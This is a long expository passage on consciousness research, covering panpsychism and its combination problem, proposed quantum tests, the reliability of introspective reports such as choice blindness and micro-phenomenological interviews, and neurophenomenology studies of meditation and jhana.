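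In *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, the physicist Rodolfo Gambini (2025) argues that entanglement can solve the combination problem. When two simple subjects become entangled, he says, they merge and lose their separate identities. Entanglement could also help with the shortage of qualities. Describing *n* entangled particles that can each spin up or down takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about a million billion for 50 particles, and different combinations of these numbers give the whole system different properties. Gambini suggests that networks of entangled molecules might interact with neurons, giving rise to perceptions and influencing which neurons fire.

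The proposal depends on whether the brain has robust entangled states linked to the firing of neurons, which scientists could check. Gambini says that finding them would make his kind of view extremely plausible. Chalmers doubts that the brain has stable entanglement on the necessary scale, and notes that even if it did, its quantum state would have a very different structure from a visual scene. Finding the entanglement would remove an obstacle to the view, but it wouldn't show that the entangled system feels anything.

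Some panpsychists accept that human minds are strongly emergent. In *Emergent Panpsychism*, Bruentrup defends a version in which new, unified experience emerges from simpler experience. This avoids the combination problem, because the new mind need not consist of the old ones. But it requires extra laws, much like Chalmers's psychophysical laws, and it brings back Kim's question about how an emergent pain could move a hand. Its supporters can say that experience at least emerges from other experience, unlike in ordinary strong emergence, but this difference is small if nobody can deduce the new experience from the old.

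### Starting without small subjects

Panprotopsychists avoid the problem of combining subjects because they hold that particles have no experience. Coleman, in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, argues that this leaves them much better off than panpsychists. He thinks the world consists of qualities that can exist without anyone experiencing them, such as a redness that no one sees. On his view, a person becomes conscious of red when the brain becomes aware of that quality.

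That moves the difficulty to awareness. According to Chalmers, Coleman explains awareness by its function. Chalmers objects that we can imagine any function being performed without anyone being aware of anything. Anyone who found that argument convincing against physicalism should find it troubling for Coleman's view too. Coleman still has to explain how a few basic qualities produce the many we experience, and why experience has the structure it does.

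Cosmopsychists begin with one large subject instead. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a September 2026 paper on assessing AI consciousness, describes individual minds on this view as partitions of a universal consciousness. This doesn't explain what separates your mind from your neighbour's, and the only boundaries we can observe are physical ones, such as the gap between two skulls. Chalmers calls this the decomposition problem and thinks it is just as hard as the combination problem. Identifying each of us with the universal mind does not solve it, because you and your neighbour would then be the same subject and should have the same experiences.

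### Whether anything could count as evidence

The effects of brain damage and anaesthesia fit panpsychism and emergence equally well, so they do not support one over the other. Strawson and Goff defend a version of panpsychism that keeps the known laws of physics, which makes it hard to see what other evidence could favour it. In *What physicists get wrong about consciousness*, Goff calls panpsychism an interpretation of physics, not a competing scientific theory. If he is right, whether electrons have experience makes no difference to the result of any experiment.

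Goff thinks panpsychism can still be the best explanation of the known fact that consciousness exists. He compares this fact with the discovery that light has the same measured speed for every observer. The discovery did not prove special relativity, but relativity was the most elegant theory that fitted it. However, relativity also predicted that moving clocks run slow, which experiments could have disproved, and panpsychism has had no such test.

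Turausky, in *Contemporary Panpsychism*, observes that panpsychists tend to argue by elimination, saying that materialism cannot explain consciousness, so panpsychism must be right. This argument is persuasive only if panpsychism explains consciousness better. The consciousness we know about is our own, and until someone explains how it comes from the experience of particles, panpsychism gives us little more reason to expect it than emergence does.

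A successful measure of consciousness might support panpsychism indirectly. Suppose a formula correctly distinguished conscious from unconscious people in every case where we could ask them, and also gave a single atom a score above zero. We might then conclude that the atom is slightly conscious. Integrated information theory could support panpsychism in this way because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, it implies a form of panpsychism without assuming it.

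But nobody could check the atom's score. Neven, Read and Rees (2021), in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, compare a plane's engine with its autopilot. If engineers predict that a new engine will take the plane to 1,000 km/h, they can time it between two markers, but they would have nothing to measure if a formula gave the autopilot a consciousness score of 1,000. Neven and colleagues favour panpsychism because they consider it the simplest view, but they don't claim that such a measure could confirm it.

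If integrated information theory succeeded, it would also be a problem for the many panpsychists who think human experience consists of the experiences of particles. The theory holds that conscious systems never overlap, so a particle that belongs to a conscious system in your brain has no experience of its own.

### Looking for departures from quantum theory

If consciousness affects how matter moves, physicists might be able to detect the effect. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, takes seriously an argument that James made in 1879. James concluded that feelings have effects because they suit our survival so well. Burns hurt, and food is pleasant when we are hungry. If feelings had no effects, evolution could not have favoured this match, and we might just as well have enjoyed burns while our hands pulled away.

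Kent lists several ways to look for a link between consciousness and departures from quantum theory:

- Check quantum computers for results that the theory does not predict.
- Develop mathematical models in which consciousness makes a quantum system settle into a definite state.
- Run quantum experiments that involve living organisms.
- Measure pairs of entangled particles at widely separated places, with a person directly observing the results at each end.

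Quantum theory usually predicts only probabilities, so a departure from it might show up as a bias in the results. If the theory gives a result a probability of one half, then in a million trials the count would usually fall within about 1,000 of 500,000. A count of 503,000 would be very hard to attribute to chance, although physicists would suspect the equipment first. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) argues that if the usual rule for quantum probabilities is exactly right, felt qualities need not have any causal role.

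Existing quantum theory gives little reason to expect a bias. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that nobody could state its laws consistently without mentioning consciousness. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) argues that the de Broglie–Bohm version reproduces the same phenomena without mentioning it. Kent acknowledges that known physics describes living creatures very well and nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly, so any effect must be subtle. He puts the chance of new laws connected with consciousness at 0.2, and the chance that such laws would allow a working "consciousness meter" at 0.15. These are personal estimates, and he says he is still struggling even to sketch a theory in which consciousness has effects and evolution explains why it suits us so well.

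Kent counts the arguments for panpsychism among the reasons to expect new laws. But whether a view predicts departures from known physics depends on how it says experience acts, not on whether it says particles have experience:

| View | Does it predict departures from known physics? |
|---|---|
| Identity theory | No. Pain acts because it is a brain process. |
| Panpsychism as Strawson and Goff defend it | No. Experience is the inner nature of what already obeys the laws. |
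| Epiphenomenalism | No. Experience has no physical effects. |
| Strong emergence with downward causation | Yes, in brains |
| Dualism in which the mind moves the body | Yes, in brains |
| Panpsychism in which experience adds its own influence | Yes, perhaps in simple matter too |

A negative result would therefore not count against Strawson's view, and a positive one would be hard to interpret. Neven and colleagues note that when the arms of spiral galaxies moved in unexpected ways, scientists introduced dark matter to explain this rather than concluding that galaxies make choices. Physicists would presumably treat an anomaly in a quantum computer the same way.

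To connect an anomaly with experience, researchers would need something like an effect that appears in people who are awake and disappears under anaesthesia. But strong emergentists and dualists could claim this effect as evidence as easily as panpsychists could. Evidence for panpsychism in particular would have to come from simple matter, which can't report whether the anomaly comes with a feeling. A theory that predicted the size of the effect in both people and atoms might solve this problem, but nobody has one.

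### What each side still has to explain

Emergentists have not explained how experience begins, and nobody has deduced a feeling from a description of neurons. Panpsychists have to explain how experience combines, which they haven't done either. Love wrote in June 2026 that combination is "at least as intractable as the original" problem, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* says that we still have no account of the mechanism. Gambini does offer one, but it relies on entanglement that researchers have yet to find in the brain.

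Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that everyone, not only panpsychists, has to explain how mental things combine, for instance how sights and sounds come to belong to a single experience. She suggests that we are ignorant of important facts about how this happens. She is right that emergentists need an account of unity, but they don't start with billions of separate subjects, so they don't have to explain how those subjects become one. And if panpsychists can appeal to ignorance, so can physicalists who say that we don't yet know enough about matter to see how it produces experience.

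Panpsychists do not have to explain how experience arose in a world without any, because they treat experience as basic. However, those who believe in psychophysical laws also treat something as basic. Chalmers thinks it is hard enough to find a theory of consciousness with the help of such laws. He compares finding one without them, using only a few basic properties of matter, to juggling seven balls with both hands tied behind one's back.

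For now, panpsychism also does little to help anyone predict things about human minds. It does not explain which of the brain's particles form a subject, or why they stop doing so in dreamless sleep. A panpsychist who wants to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious has to use the same brain measurements as everyone else.

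## Collecting first-person reports and checking their accuracy

Brain measurements of consciousness depend on first-person reports. Researchers have found every candidate neural correlate of consciousness by matching brain activity to what someone said or signalled, even if only by squeezing a hand. They cannot avoid relying on these reports, but they can choose better ones over crude ones.

Crude reports can mislead. A researcher who recorded only whether the volunteers responded under ketamine would have missed the vivid dreams they described on waking.

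### Ratings, questionnaires and beepers

The quickest method is to ask for a rating. On a scale that Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard introduced in 2004, people say whether they had no experience of a stimulus, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience or a clear one. Someone who had only a glimpse might say "no" if the only other choice was "yes", and Ian Phillips suspects that blindsight patients do this. Ratings also make long studies practical. Kok and Singer (2016), in *Phenomenological Fingerprints of Four Meditations*, compared people's ratings of their mood, mind-wandering and body awareness before and after daily practice over nine months.

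Questionnaires cover more aspects of experience. Ronald Pekala's Phenomenology of Consciousness Inventory asks people to recall a few minutes of experience and rate it between pairs of opposite statements about things such as imagery, attention and the sense of time. Some items are near-duplicates, so researchers can spot people who answer carelessly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Neurophenomenology* (Berkovich-Ohana, Dor-Ziderman and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of data "thin". It is easy to collect from many people and to compare with brain recordings, but people can only answer the questions the researcher thought of. Long interviews produce "thick" data, which can reveal something unexpected but take far more work to analyse and are harder to generalise from.

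The psychologist Russell Hurlburt's method, descriptive experience sampling, falls in between. A participant carries a beeper that sounds at random times during an ordinary day. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it, such as hearing a line of a song in their head while looking for a parking space. Within about a day, an interviewer goes through these moments with them and tries to separate what was in the experience from what they have added since. The random timing stops people from choosing their most interesting moments, but it also means the beeper will almost never sound during a rare experience.

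Researchers can also train the observer. Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues suggest working with experienced meditators, because many kinds of meditation involve noticing when attention has wandered from the breath and what drew it away. In *Training novice practitioners to reliably report their meditation experience*, Abdoun, Zorn and colleagues (2019) taught novices to describe their meditation using a shared set of dimensions. Their reports were related to their history of practice, not to a tendency to give answers that made them look good.

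### The micro-phenomenological interview

The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch developed a more detailed kind of interview, now usually called micro-phenomenological, and Claire Petitmengin brought it into cognitive science. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, describe how it works:

1. The interviewer and the participant settle on one specific moment, such as a choice the participant made a minute ago. If the participant starts to explain how they usually choose, the interviewer brings them back to that moment.
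2. The participant recalls what they saw, heard and felt, until the past scene is more vivid to them than the room they are in. People in this state often look into empty space, speak slowly and use concrete words.
3. The interviewer asks how things happened, never why. "Why did you choose her?" invites a justification, while "What happened when you saw the pictures?" invites a description. The questions should not suggest an answer.
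4. They go through the moment several times, in finer detail each time.
5. The interviewer repeats parts of the account back, so that the participant can correct them.

One transcript shows how this can turn a vague answer into a usable one. A man named Rodolphe had taken two seconds to choose between photographs of two women. He first said that he had looked at the prettier one and told himself that the other would need something special to compete with her. The interviewer asked whether he had really said this in his head. After a pause, he answered that he hadn't, and that it was "mostly a reflex". The interviewer then asked whether he had looked at the whole face or part of it. He said he had first noticed the contrast between her black hair and white skin, then her eyes, then the shape of her jaw, and that he already found her pretty while looking at her hair and forehead.

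A researcher can't check an answer like "a reflex". The later account has an order, and a researcher could compare it with a recording of his eye movements, as Petitmengin and colleagues suggest for descriptions like this. He also withdrew the sentence he had at first claimed to have said to himself. But some of the detail may have come from the questions. When the interviewer asked whether he had looked at the hair and forehead together or one after the other, he took five seconds to answer "at the same time". He may have been remembering, or he may have picked one of the two answers offered.

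### Nisbett and Wilson's case against introspection

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known attack on such reports before this method existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When people explain what they did, they rely on common-sense theories about what usually causes such behaviour, so their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be obvious.

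In one of the studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning the related pairs raised the rate of target answers like "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but when asked to explain their answers, they said things like "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers suggested that the pairs had affected them, about a third agreed that they probably had. But for some words, the number of people who claimed an effect was more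 than twice the number the pairs could have influenced, so many of them were probably guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson also cite a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier brushed against one cord and set it swinging. Most people then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, solving the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

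These results are strong evidence about people's knowledge of *causes*, but much weaker evidence about their knowledge of their own experience. The effect of position becomes visible only when someone compares many shoppers, so a single shopper could not have discovered it by paying closer attention. A shopper who said that the stockings on the right looked better made may have described exactly how they looked to her. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

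### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested whether people would notice if someone switched the outcome of their choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead.

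People noticed only 13% of the switches straight away, or 26% counting those they later said they had noticed. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made.

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment with 80 people, who noticed 27.5% of the switches. One person said a face they had turned down looked kind and reminded them of a good friend. The researchers then compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of switched ones, using word counts and a computer analysis of meaning, and found very few differences. If people can explain a choice they never made just as well as one they did, their explanations of real choices may also be inventions. But Petitmengin and colleagues point out that everyone had a photograph in front of them while they talked, so they may have described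 the face they could see. The two sets of explanations would then be similar whether or not people could have remembered their reasons.

People may also notice a switch and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer switched eight of each person's choices. Only ten people said anything about the first switch when it happened, but 31 could identify it later. Another ten never mentioned a switch during the experiment. When the researchers told them about the trick, they picked out almost seven of the eight on average, and nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of them admitted making up reasons for choosing those pictures.

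The evidence is weaker for faces, which are harder to remember. The 23 participants in a second experiment could later identify only 29% of the switched faces they had not mentioned at the time. Their pupils widened more when they saw a switched face than a chosen one, even for switches they never reported. The researchers take this as evidence that people noticed, but a wider pupil might only show that the brain registered a mismatch, just as blindsight patients respond to things they apparently do not experience.

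Social pressure probably explains why some participants in choice blindness experiments don't report a switch. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people were more likely to report a switch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. That makes choice blindness look less like a general failure of self-knowledge, but it also makes first-person reports harder to rely on, because participants who know that a picture is wrong may still say what they think the researcher expects.

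### Whether a better interview helps

Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 30 students who had no training in introspection. The experimenter switched three of each student's choices. For two of these, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons, as Johansson's team had done. For the other, the photograph stayed face down during a micro-phenomenological interview of 17 to 45 minutes about the choice, which had taken about three seconds.

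Students detected the switch in 80% of the trials with an interview (20 of 25) and in 33% of those without one (16 of 48). These figures include switches that students identified only with some difficulty after the researchers had revealed the trick. The difference is larger, at 68% against 19%, if we count only the cases in which students noticed immediately or later pointed to the right photograph without hesitation. We would expect people to forget a face over half an hour, so the interview must have helped them a great deal.

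The interviewer knew which photographs had been switched, and might have given this away through tone or manner. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewer never suggested anything about the faces, and that the recordings confirm this. An interviewer who did not know would still have been better, because tone of voice does not show up in a transcript.

It is also less clear what the students had learned to report. The interviewer repeatedly asked them to picture the faces, so it's not surprising that they remembered the faces better. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable too. Some described comparing noses and mouths one at a time, as in a spot-the-difference puzzle, and others imagined meeting the woman at a bakery. These descriptions may well be accurate, but recognising a photograph does not confirm them, because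 a student could remember both faces perfectly and still be wrong about why one appealed more. The study shows that a poor report may come from a poor question, but not that people can observe the causes Nisbett and Wilson had in mind, such as the position of the stockings.

### Confident disagreement about ordinary experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further than Nisbett and Wilson. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people are often wrong about their *current* experience, including experience that is calm, ordinary and in plain view. He points to questions on which sincere people confidently disagree:

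- Do you feel your feet in your shoes all day, or only when you think about them?
- Does thinking have an experience of its own, apart from the words and images that come with it?
- How much of what you see is clear at any one moment? Many people say most of it. But if you look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, you will probably not be able to read it until it is almost in front of you.

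Schwitzgebel also studied reports of dreams. In a 1942 survey, 71% of 277 American students said that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel asked 124 students the same question in 2001, only 18% said so. He doubts that dreams had changed so much. People may have described their dreams as if they resembled the films and television of their day. If so, at least one group was badly wrong about something they experienced every night.

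People might really differ in some of these cases, as they do in how vividly they can picture a friend's face. The dream surveys also test memory as much as introspection. The playing card result is harder to explain in these ways, because many people change their minds once they try it. Schwitzgebel does not claim that every report is wrong, and nobody seriously doubts a person who says that a burn hurts. His examples mostly concern experience outside the centre of attention, or general features that people rarely think about, but a theory of consciousness has to get these right too.

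In the early 1900s, researchers in Würzburg asked people to perform a simple mental task, such as lifting two weights and saying which was heavier, and then describe what had gone through their minds. The observers often reported that the judgement simply came, with no image or sensation that seemed to constitute it. At Cornell, Edward Titchener held that all conscious thought consists of sensations, images and feelings. His trained observers looked for these and found them, for example as faint pictures or slight muscular strains. Each side said the other had observed badly, and neither had an independent way to check. The dispute over "imageless thought" helped behaviourists such as John Watson argue that psychologists should give up introspection.

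In a 2008 study by Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey, participants also reported thoughts without words or images in roughly a quarter of sampled moments. Titchener could still have said that they missed something faint. But these participants were ordinary students with no laboratory's theory to defend, and a machine chose the moments. Researchers now also record their interviews so that others can check whether the questions were leading. Where they can, they compare reports with behaviour or brain activity. This comparison matters most because more introspection by the same observers would not have settled the old dispute.

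### Whether meditators observe more accurately

If introspection is a skill, people who practise it for thousands of hours should be better at it. *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy* (Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues, 2012) tested this in 38 meditators with between one and 15,000 hours of experience. The participants did a body scan for about half an hour, moving their attention slowly over the body and noticing any sensations. They then rated how clear or intense the sensations had been in 20 places, from the lips to the calves.

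The researchers compared these ratings with two published measures of each place's sensitivity: the smallest distance at which a person can feel two points on the skin as separate, and how much of the brain's touch area serves that part of the body. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's ratings perfectly matched the ranking from the two measures combined, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.44 for the nine most experienced meditators and −0.11 for the nine least experienced. As a group, the experienced meditators gave the highest ratings to their lips and thumbs, while the novices gave the highest to their backs.

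This is suggestive, but the objective measure has serious limits. It came from averages for other people, so nobody knows how sensitive these meditators' own thumbs were. Nothing was touching most of the places they rated, and sensations that arise while a person sits still need not be strongest where the skin is most sensitive to touch. A novice who has been sitting upright for half an hour may be right that the strongest sensations are in the back. Teachers of the body scan also say that the fingertips and face tend to give clearer sensations than the back and legs, so experienced meditators may have known what they were supposed to feel.

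Fox and colleagues acknowledge that people who already observe themselves well may be more likely to keep meditating. To rule this out, researchers have to test people before and after training, and the results of such tests are mixed. *Executive control and felt concentrative engagement following intensive meditation training* mentions an experiment in which people made fewer mistakes about very faint touches after six days of body scanning. But *Meditation focused on self-observation of the body impairs metacognitive efficiency* (Schmidt, Reyes and colleagues, 2019) found that body-focused training made people worse at judging their own performance. The study measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, allowing for how good they are at the task. Of 50 people, those who practised observing the body showed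 a clear decline, while those who practised observing their thoughts and other mental events tended to improve (Reyes, 2019).

The two kinds of result do not strictly conflict, because noticing a tingle and knowing whether you got an answer right are different abilities. But they are evidence against treating "introspective accuracy" as a single ability that any meditation improves. Bryce, Neuenschwander and Eberhart note in *Mindfulness Experience and Metacognitive Monitoring in Young Meditation Practitioners* that few studies have used objective tasks to test the link between mindfulness and metacognition. For now, researchers have better reason to trust meditators' reports about the particular things they have practised observing than their reports about experience in general.

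### Common errors and how to check for them

Each of the main sources of error has at least a partial check:

| What goes wrong | Example | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A meditator describes a whole week's retreat from its best hour. | Ask soon afterwards, about one specific moment. |
| Expectation | A participant reports calm because the study is about calm. | Hide the hypothesis from participants and, where possible, from interviewers. Include a comparison group that expects the same benefit. |
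| Learned doctrine | A student describes the stage of meditation that comes next in the book. | Ask for details that the book does not mention, and compare people from different traditions. |
| Change caused by observing | Someone listening to music stops enjoying it when they start to examine their enjoyment. | Interrupt at random and ask about the moment before. Also record some sessions without asking for reports. |
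| Selection of exceptional people | Only those who have had striking experiences volunteer. | Enrol people before they begin training, and report on everyone, including those who drop out. |

Doctrine is especially hard to deal with because meditators learn it along with the skill. Training can change how people interpret even simple feelings. *Knowing Ourselves Together* describes experiments in which people learned to treat a feeling of ease, normally a sign that something is familiar, as a sign that it is unfamiliar. A teacher could presumably also change how students interpret the feelings that arise in meditation.

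Buddhist teachers have long known about this problem. *What is Absent from Contemplative Neuroscience?* (Rappert, Colombetti and Coopmans, 2017) describes a twentieth-century Burmese manual that tells teachers to interview their students regularly and ask follow-up questions, to separate what students have experienced from what they have read or heard. These interviews resemble micro-phenomenological interviews, except that the teacher already has a view about what students ought to find.

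Tradition can also lead people to say too little. In 1992, scientists visited senior Tibetan monks in retreat whom the Tibetan government-in-exile had recommended, but the monks denied any special attainment. The scientists later learned that monastic rules forbid boasting of spiritual accomplishments. Meditators who are willing to describe advanced states to a laboratory may therefore be unusual even among advanced meditators.

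Comparing traditions can help separate an experience from the language people use for it. Brahinsky, Mago and colleagues (2024), in *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, interviewed American Christians who speak in tongues and people who practise jhāna, a Buddhist meditation of deep concentration. At a conference, they showed the audience quotations from both groups with the religious wording removed. One person described letting go of everything and seeming to fall, and another described trembling and feeling lighter as they gave up control. The audience split about evenly on which tradition each came from. This was an informal demonstration with quotations the researchers had chosen, and the words they removed may have described part of the experience. A stronger test would use randomly selected reports and readers who did not know what the researchers hoped to find.

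### What an accurate report tells us

During a body scan, a meditator might say that her lips are tingling more strongly than her back, that energy flowing through her body causes this, and that the tingling is pure consciousness and nothing physical. The checks described above apply mainly to her claim about how the sensations feel. If she gives the same description when someone asks again in different words, and she has no reason to expect one answer over another, we have fairly good grounds to believe her on this point.

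Her claim about energy is about a cause, and she has little advantage over anyone else in identifying causes. She can't feel how many nerve endings she has in her lips, just as the shoppers couldn't feel the effect of the stockings' position. People sometimes know what is causing an experience, for example when a shoe pinches and the pain stops as soon as they take it off. But they know this because they have in effect done a small experiment, which others can repeat.

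None of these methods tests her claim about what the tingling ultimately is. Strawson thinks that having an experience reveals its nature, but the accuracy experiments can't test that. They compared reports with photographs, correct answers and the sensitivity of skin, and nobody has an independent measure of an experience's ultimate nature. An identity theorist, a dualist and a panpsychist could all accept that her lips tingle more than her back.

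An accurate description of how experience seems can still be evidence against a theory. For example, a report of awareness without any content would be evidence against integrated information theory's composition axiom.

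## Combining meditators' reports with brain recordings

A meditator's description of her experience is more useful if researchers also know what her brain was doing at the time. In *Neurophenomenology* (1996), the biologist Francisco Varela proposed a research programme to combine the two kinds of evidence, and presented it as a remedy for the hard problem.

Varela agreed with Chalmers that experience can't be reduced to anything else. Chalmers had concluded that science needs an extra ingredient, such as psychophysical laws. Varela thought no extra ingredient could close the gap between the brain and experience, and that scientists should work on a more practical problem. Neuroscientists spend years learning to measure the brain, but hardly any of them train to observe experience. He compared this to people having a sense of rhythm but never being taught to dance.

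Varela wanted researchers to use brain measurements and trained observers' descriptions of their experience to check and revise each other. For example, the present seems to have some duration. When you listen to a tune, the note that has just ended still affects how you hear the current one, and you already expect the next. Some neuroscientists think that synchronised firing across the brain underlies each conscious moment. Varela argued that they should judge this idea partly by whether it helps explain how long such a moment seems to last.

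### How mutual constraint works

The neuroscientist Antoine Lutz and the philosopher Evan Thompson set out the method in more detail. As Lutz and Thompson (2003), in a paper also called *Neurophenomenology*, describe it, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Train the observers. They learn to set aside their beliefs about an experience and to notice how they are perceiving something as well as what they perceive.
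2. Let them define the categories. They repeat a task many times and answer open questions until they find descriptions that stay stable.
3. Sort the trials by those categories.
4. Look for brain activity that differs between the categories.
5. Use the brain activity to question the descriptions. If the recordings split one category in two, for instance, the researcher can ask whether the observer has overlooked a difference.

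The last step makes the constraint mutual. *An Overview of Neurophenomenological Approaches to Meditation*, by Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues, mentions neurofeedback as one way to do this. A meditator watches a live measure of her brain activity and compares it with what she is experiencing.

Training can also change the experience researchers want to study. Lutz and Thompson accept this and compare it to learning to taste wine, which changes what a person notices but can still teach them about wine. They leave open how far results from trained observers apply to everyone else.

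### The depth illusion

Lutz, Varela and their colleagues tried the method in a pilot study published in 2002. Four people looked at a pattern of dots for seven seconds. The pattern then changed slightly, so that each eye received a different image and a three-dimensional shape gradually appeared, as in a Magic Eye picture. Participants pressed a button once the shape was complete and briefly described what the trial had been like. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity throughout.

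During training, the participants had worked out their own categories with the researchers, who grouped them into three main kinds:

- **Steady readiness:** They felt prepared, and the shape appeared without any sense of interruption.
- **Fragmented readiness:** They had tried to be ready but were a little tired or distracted, and the shape slightly surprised them.
- **Unreadiness:** The shape interrupted them in the middle of a thought.

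One participant added a state of open attention without active preparation and found it very different from steady readiness. A questionnaire written beforehand might not have included this open state.

For one participant, Lutz and Thompson give the number of trials in two of the categories, and the differences between them are large:

| | Steady readiness | Unreadiness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 154 | 38 |
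| Average reaction time | 300 milliseconds | 600 milliseconds |
| Before the shape | Electrodes at the front of the head synchronise early. | No stable synchrony |
| After the shape appears | The frontal synchrony continues. | Front and back fall out of step, and frontal synchrony forms slowly. |

If the researchers had averaged these 192 trials together, they would have found a reaction time of about 360 milliseconds:

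(154 × 300 + 38 × 600) / 192 ≈ 359

That figure describes neither kind of trial well. Averaging the brain recordings would have caused a similar problem, because the ready trials would have outweighed the others. The participant's own descriptions explained some of this variation between trials, which researchers often treat as noise.

When they felt prepared, all four participants had more fast activity (30–70 Hz) at the front of the head before the shape appeared. The detailed patterns of synchrony differed widely between people, but each person's stayed much the same over several days. Averaging across people would therefore also have hidden these individual patterns.

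The main weakness is that participants described each trial after pressing the button. Someone who noticed that they had been slow might have concluded that they had been unprepared. The differences in brain activity before the shape appeared don't rule this out, because a wandering mind could have slowed the response, and the slow response could then have shaped the description. The researchers could have tested this by comparing ready and unready trials with similar reaction times.

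The study also did not reach the fifth step. Participants' reports guided the analysis of the brain recordings, but Lutz and Thompson describe no case in which the recordings led a participant to revise a report. For recordings influencing reports, they cite only preliminary work with people who have epilepsy.

### Losing the boundary of the self

Later studies have used more people and more elaborate descriptions. Lutz and colleagues describe a study in which 46 experienced meditators learned to dissolve their sense of a boundary between themselves and the world, and to hold that state while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields.

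A meditator who says "my sense of self dissolved" might no longer feel where their body ends, or might still feel their body but not feel in control of it. The researchers used micro-phenomenological interviews to separate six aspects of the experience, including control, location and bodily sensation. When meditators reported losing the sense of self completely, a brain rhythm called beta weakened in the posterior medial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain where the two halves face each other.

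This links a brain measure to a much more specific experience than "meditating". Lutz and colleagues also say that assessments of recent, specific experiences have predicted behaviour and brain activity somewhat better than standard mindfulness questionnaires. That is a good reason for researchers to put more effort into collecting reports, even if they have no interest in Varela's philosophy.

### Jhāna in the scanner

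Jhāna, the Buddhist practice of deep concentration, is useful to researchers because its states follow a fixed order. Experienced meditators describe eight of them. The first four begin with intense joy and become calmer, and the last four, called "formless", involve experiences such as boundless space and nothingness. Meditators can press a button as they move from one state to the next.

Two studies recorded these states with a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which is much more powerful than an ordinary hospital scanner. *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (Treves, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied one man many times. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025) studied a group.

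| | Treves and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | One man, aged 52 | 20 people, aged 26 to 67 |
| Practice | At least 20,000 hours | About 20,500 hours on average |
| Jhāna recordings | 27 | 22 |
| Average recording | 8.5 minutes | 33.6 minutes |
| What they measured | How connections between brain networks changed over time | Local coordination and large-scale patterns of activity |

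Both studies compared jhāna with two ordinary mental tasks, remembering recent events and counting down from 10,000 in fives. The researchers did not use rest as a comparison, because experienced meditators may start meditating when they have nothing to do.

#### One man, 27 recordings

Treves and colleagues divided the recordings into overlapping stretches of about 46 seconds and had a computer group those with similar connections. After discarding two patterns that appeared only in one noisy recording, they had three:

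- In one, part of the default mode network, which is active when the mind wanders, tended to become less active as the rest of the brain became more active. This pattern took up 31% of the time in jhāna and 19% in the ordinary tasks, and it became more common in the later jhānas.
- In another, connections were strong across most of the brain. It took up 27% of the time in jhāna and 16% in the tasks, and it became less common in the later jhānas.
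- In the third, connections were weak. It took up 42% of the time in jhāna and 65% in the tasks.

The patterns did not match the eight jhānas one to one, although similar patterns have matched the stages of sleep that way. This may be partly because eight jhānas in eight and a half minutes leaves only about a minute for each, so a 46-second stretch could easily mix one with the next.

The man also rated his experience after each recording. In the formless jhānas, he reported more physical sensation when the strongly connected pattern lasted longer (a correlation of 0.60). He reported narrower attention in recordings with more of this pattern, but that correlation was weaker (−0.43). The researchers tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests. His ratings of bliss, equanimity and inner speech were unrelated to any of the patterns.

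Treves and colleagues suggest that the default mode pattern reflects the quieting of verbal thought. The man reported less verbal thought as he went deeper, but the recordings in which he reported less of it did not contain more of the pattern. Under Varela's method, this mismatch is a reason to doubt the interpretation or to ask the man more precisely what had become quiet.

#### Twenty meditators

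Yang and colleagues measured how closely the activity of each small spot in the brain matched that of its neighbours. As the meditators moved through the jhānas, this local coordination fell at the front of the brain and rose in areas towards the back that handle vision and the body. The researchers had found the same shift in an earlier study of a single meditator.

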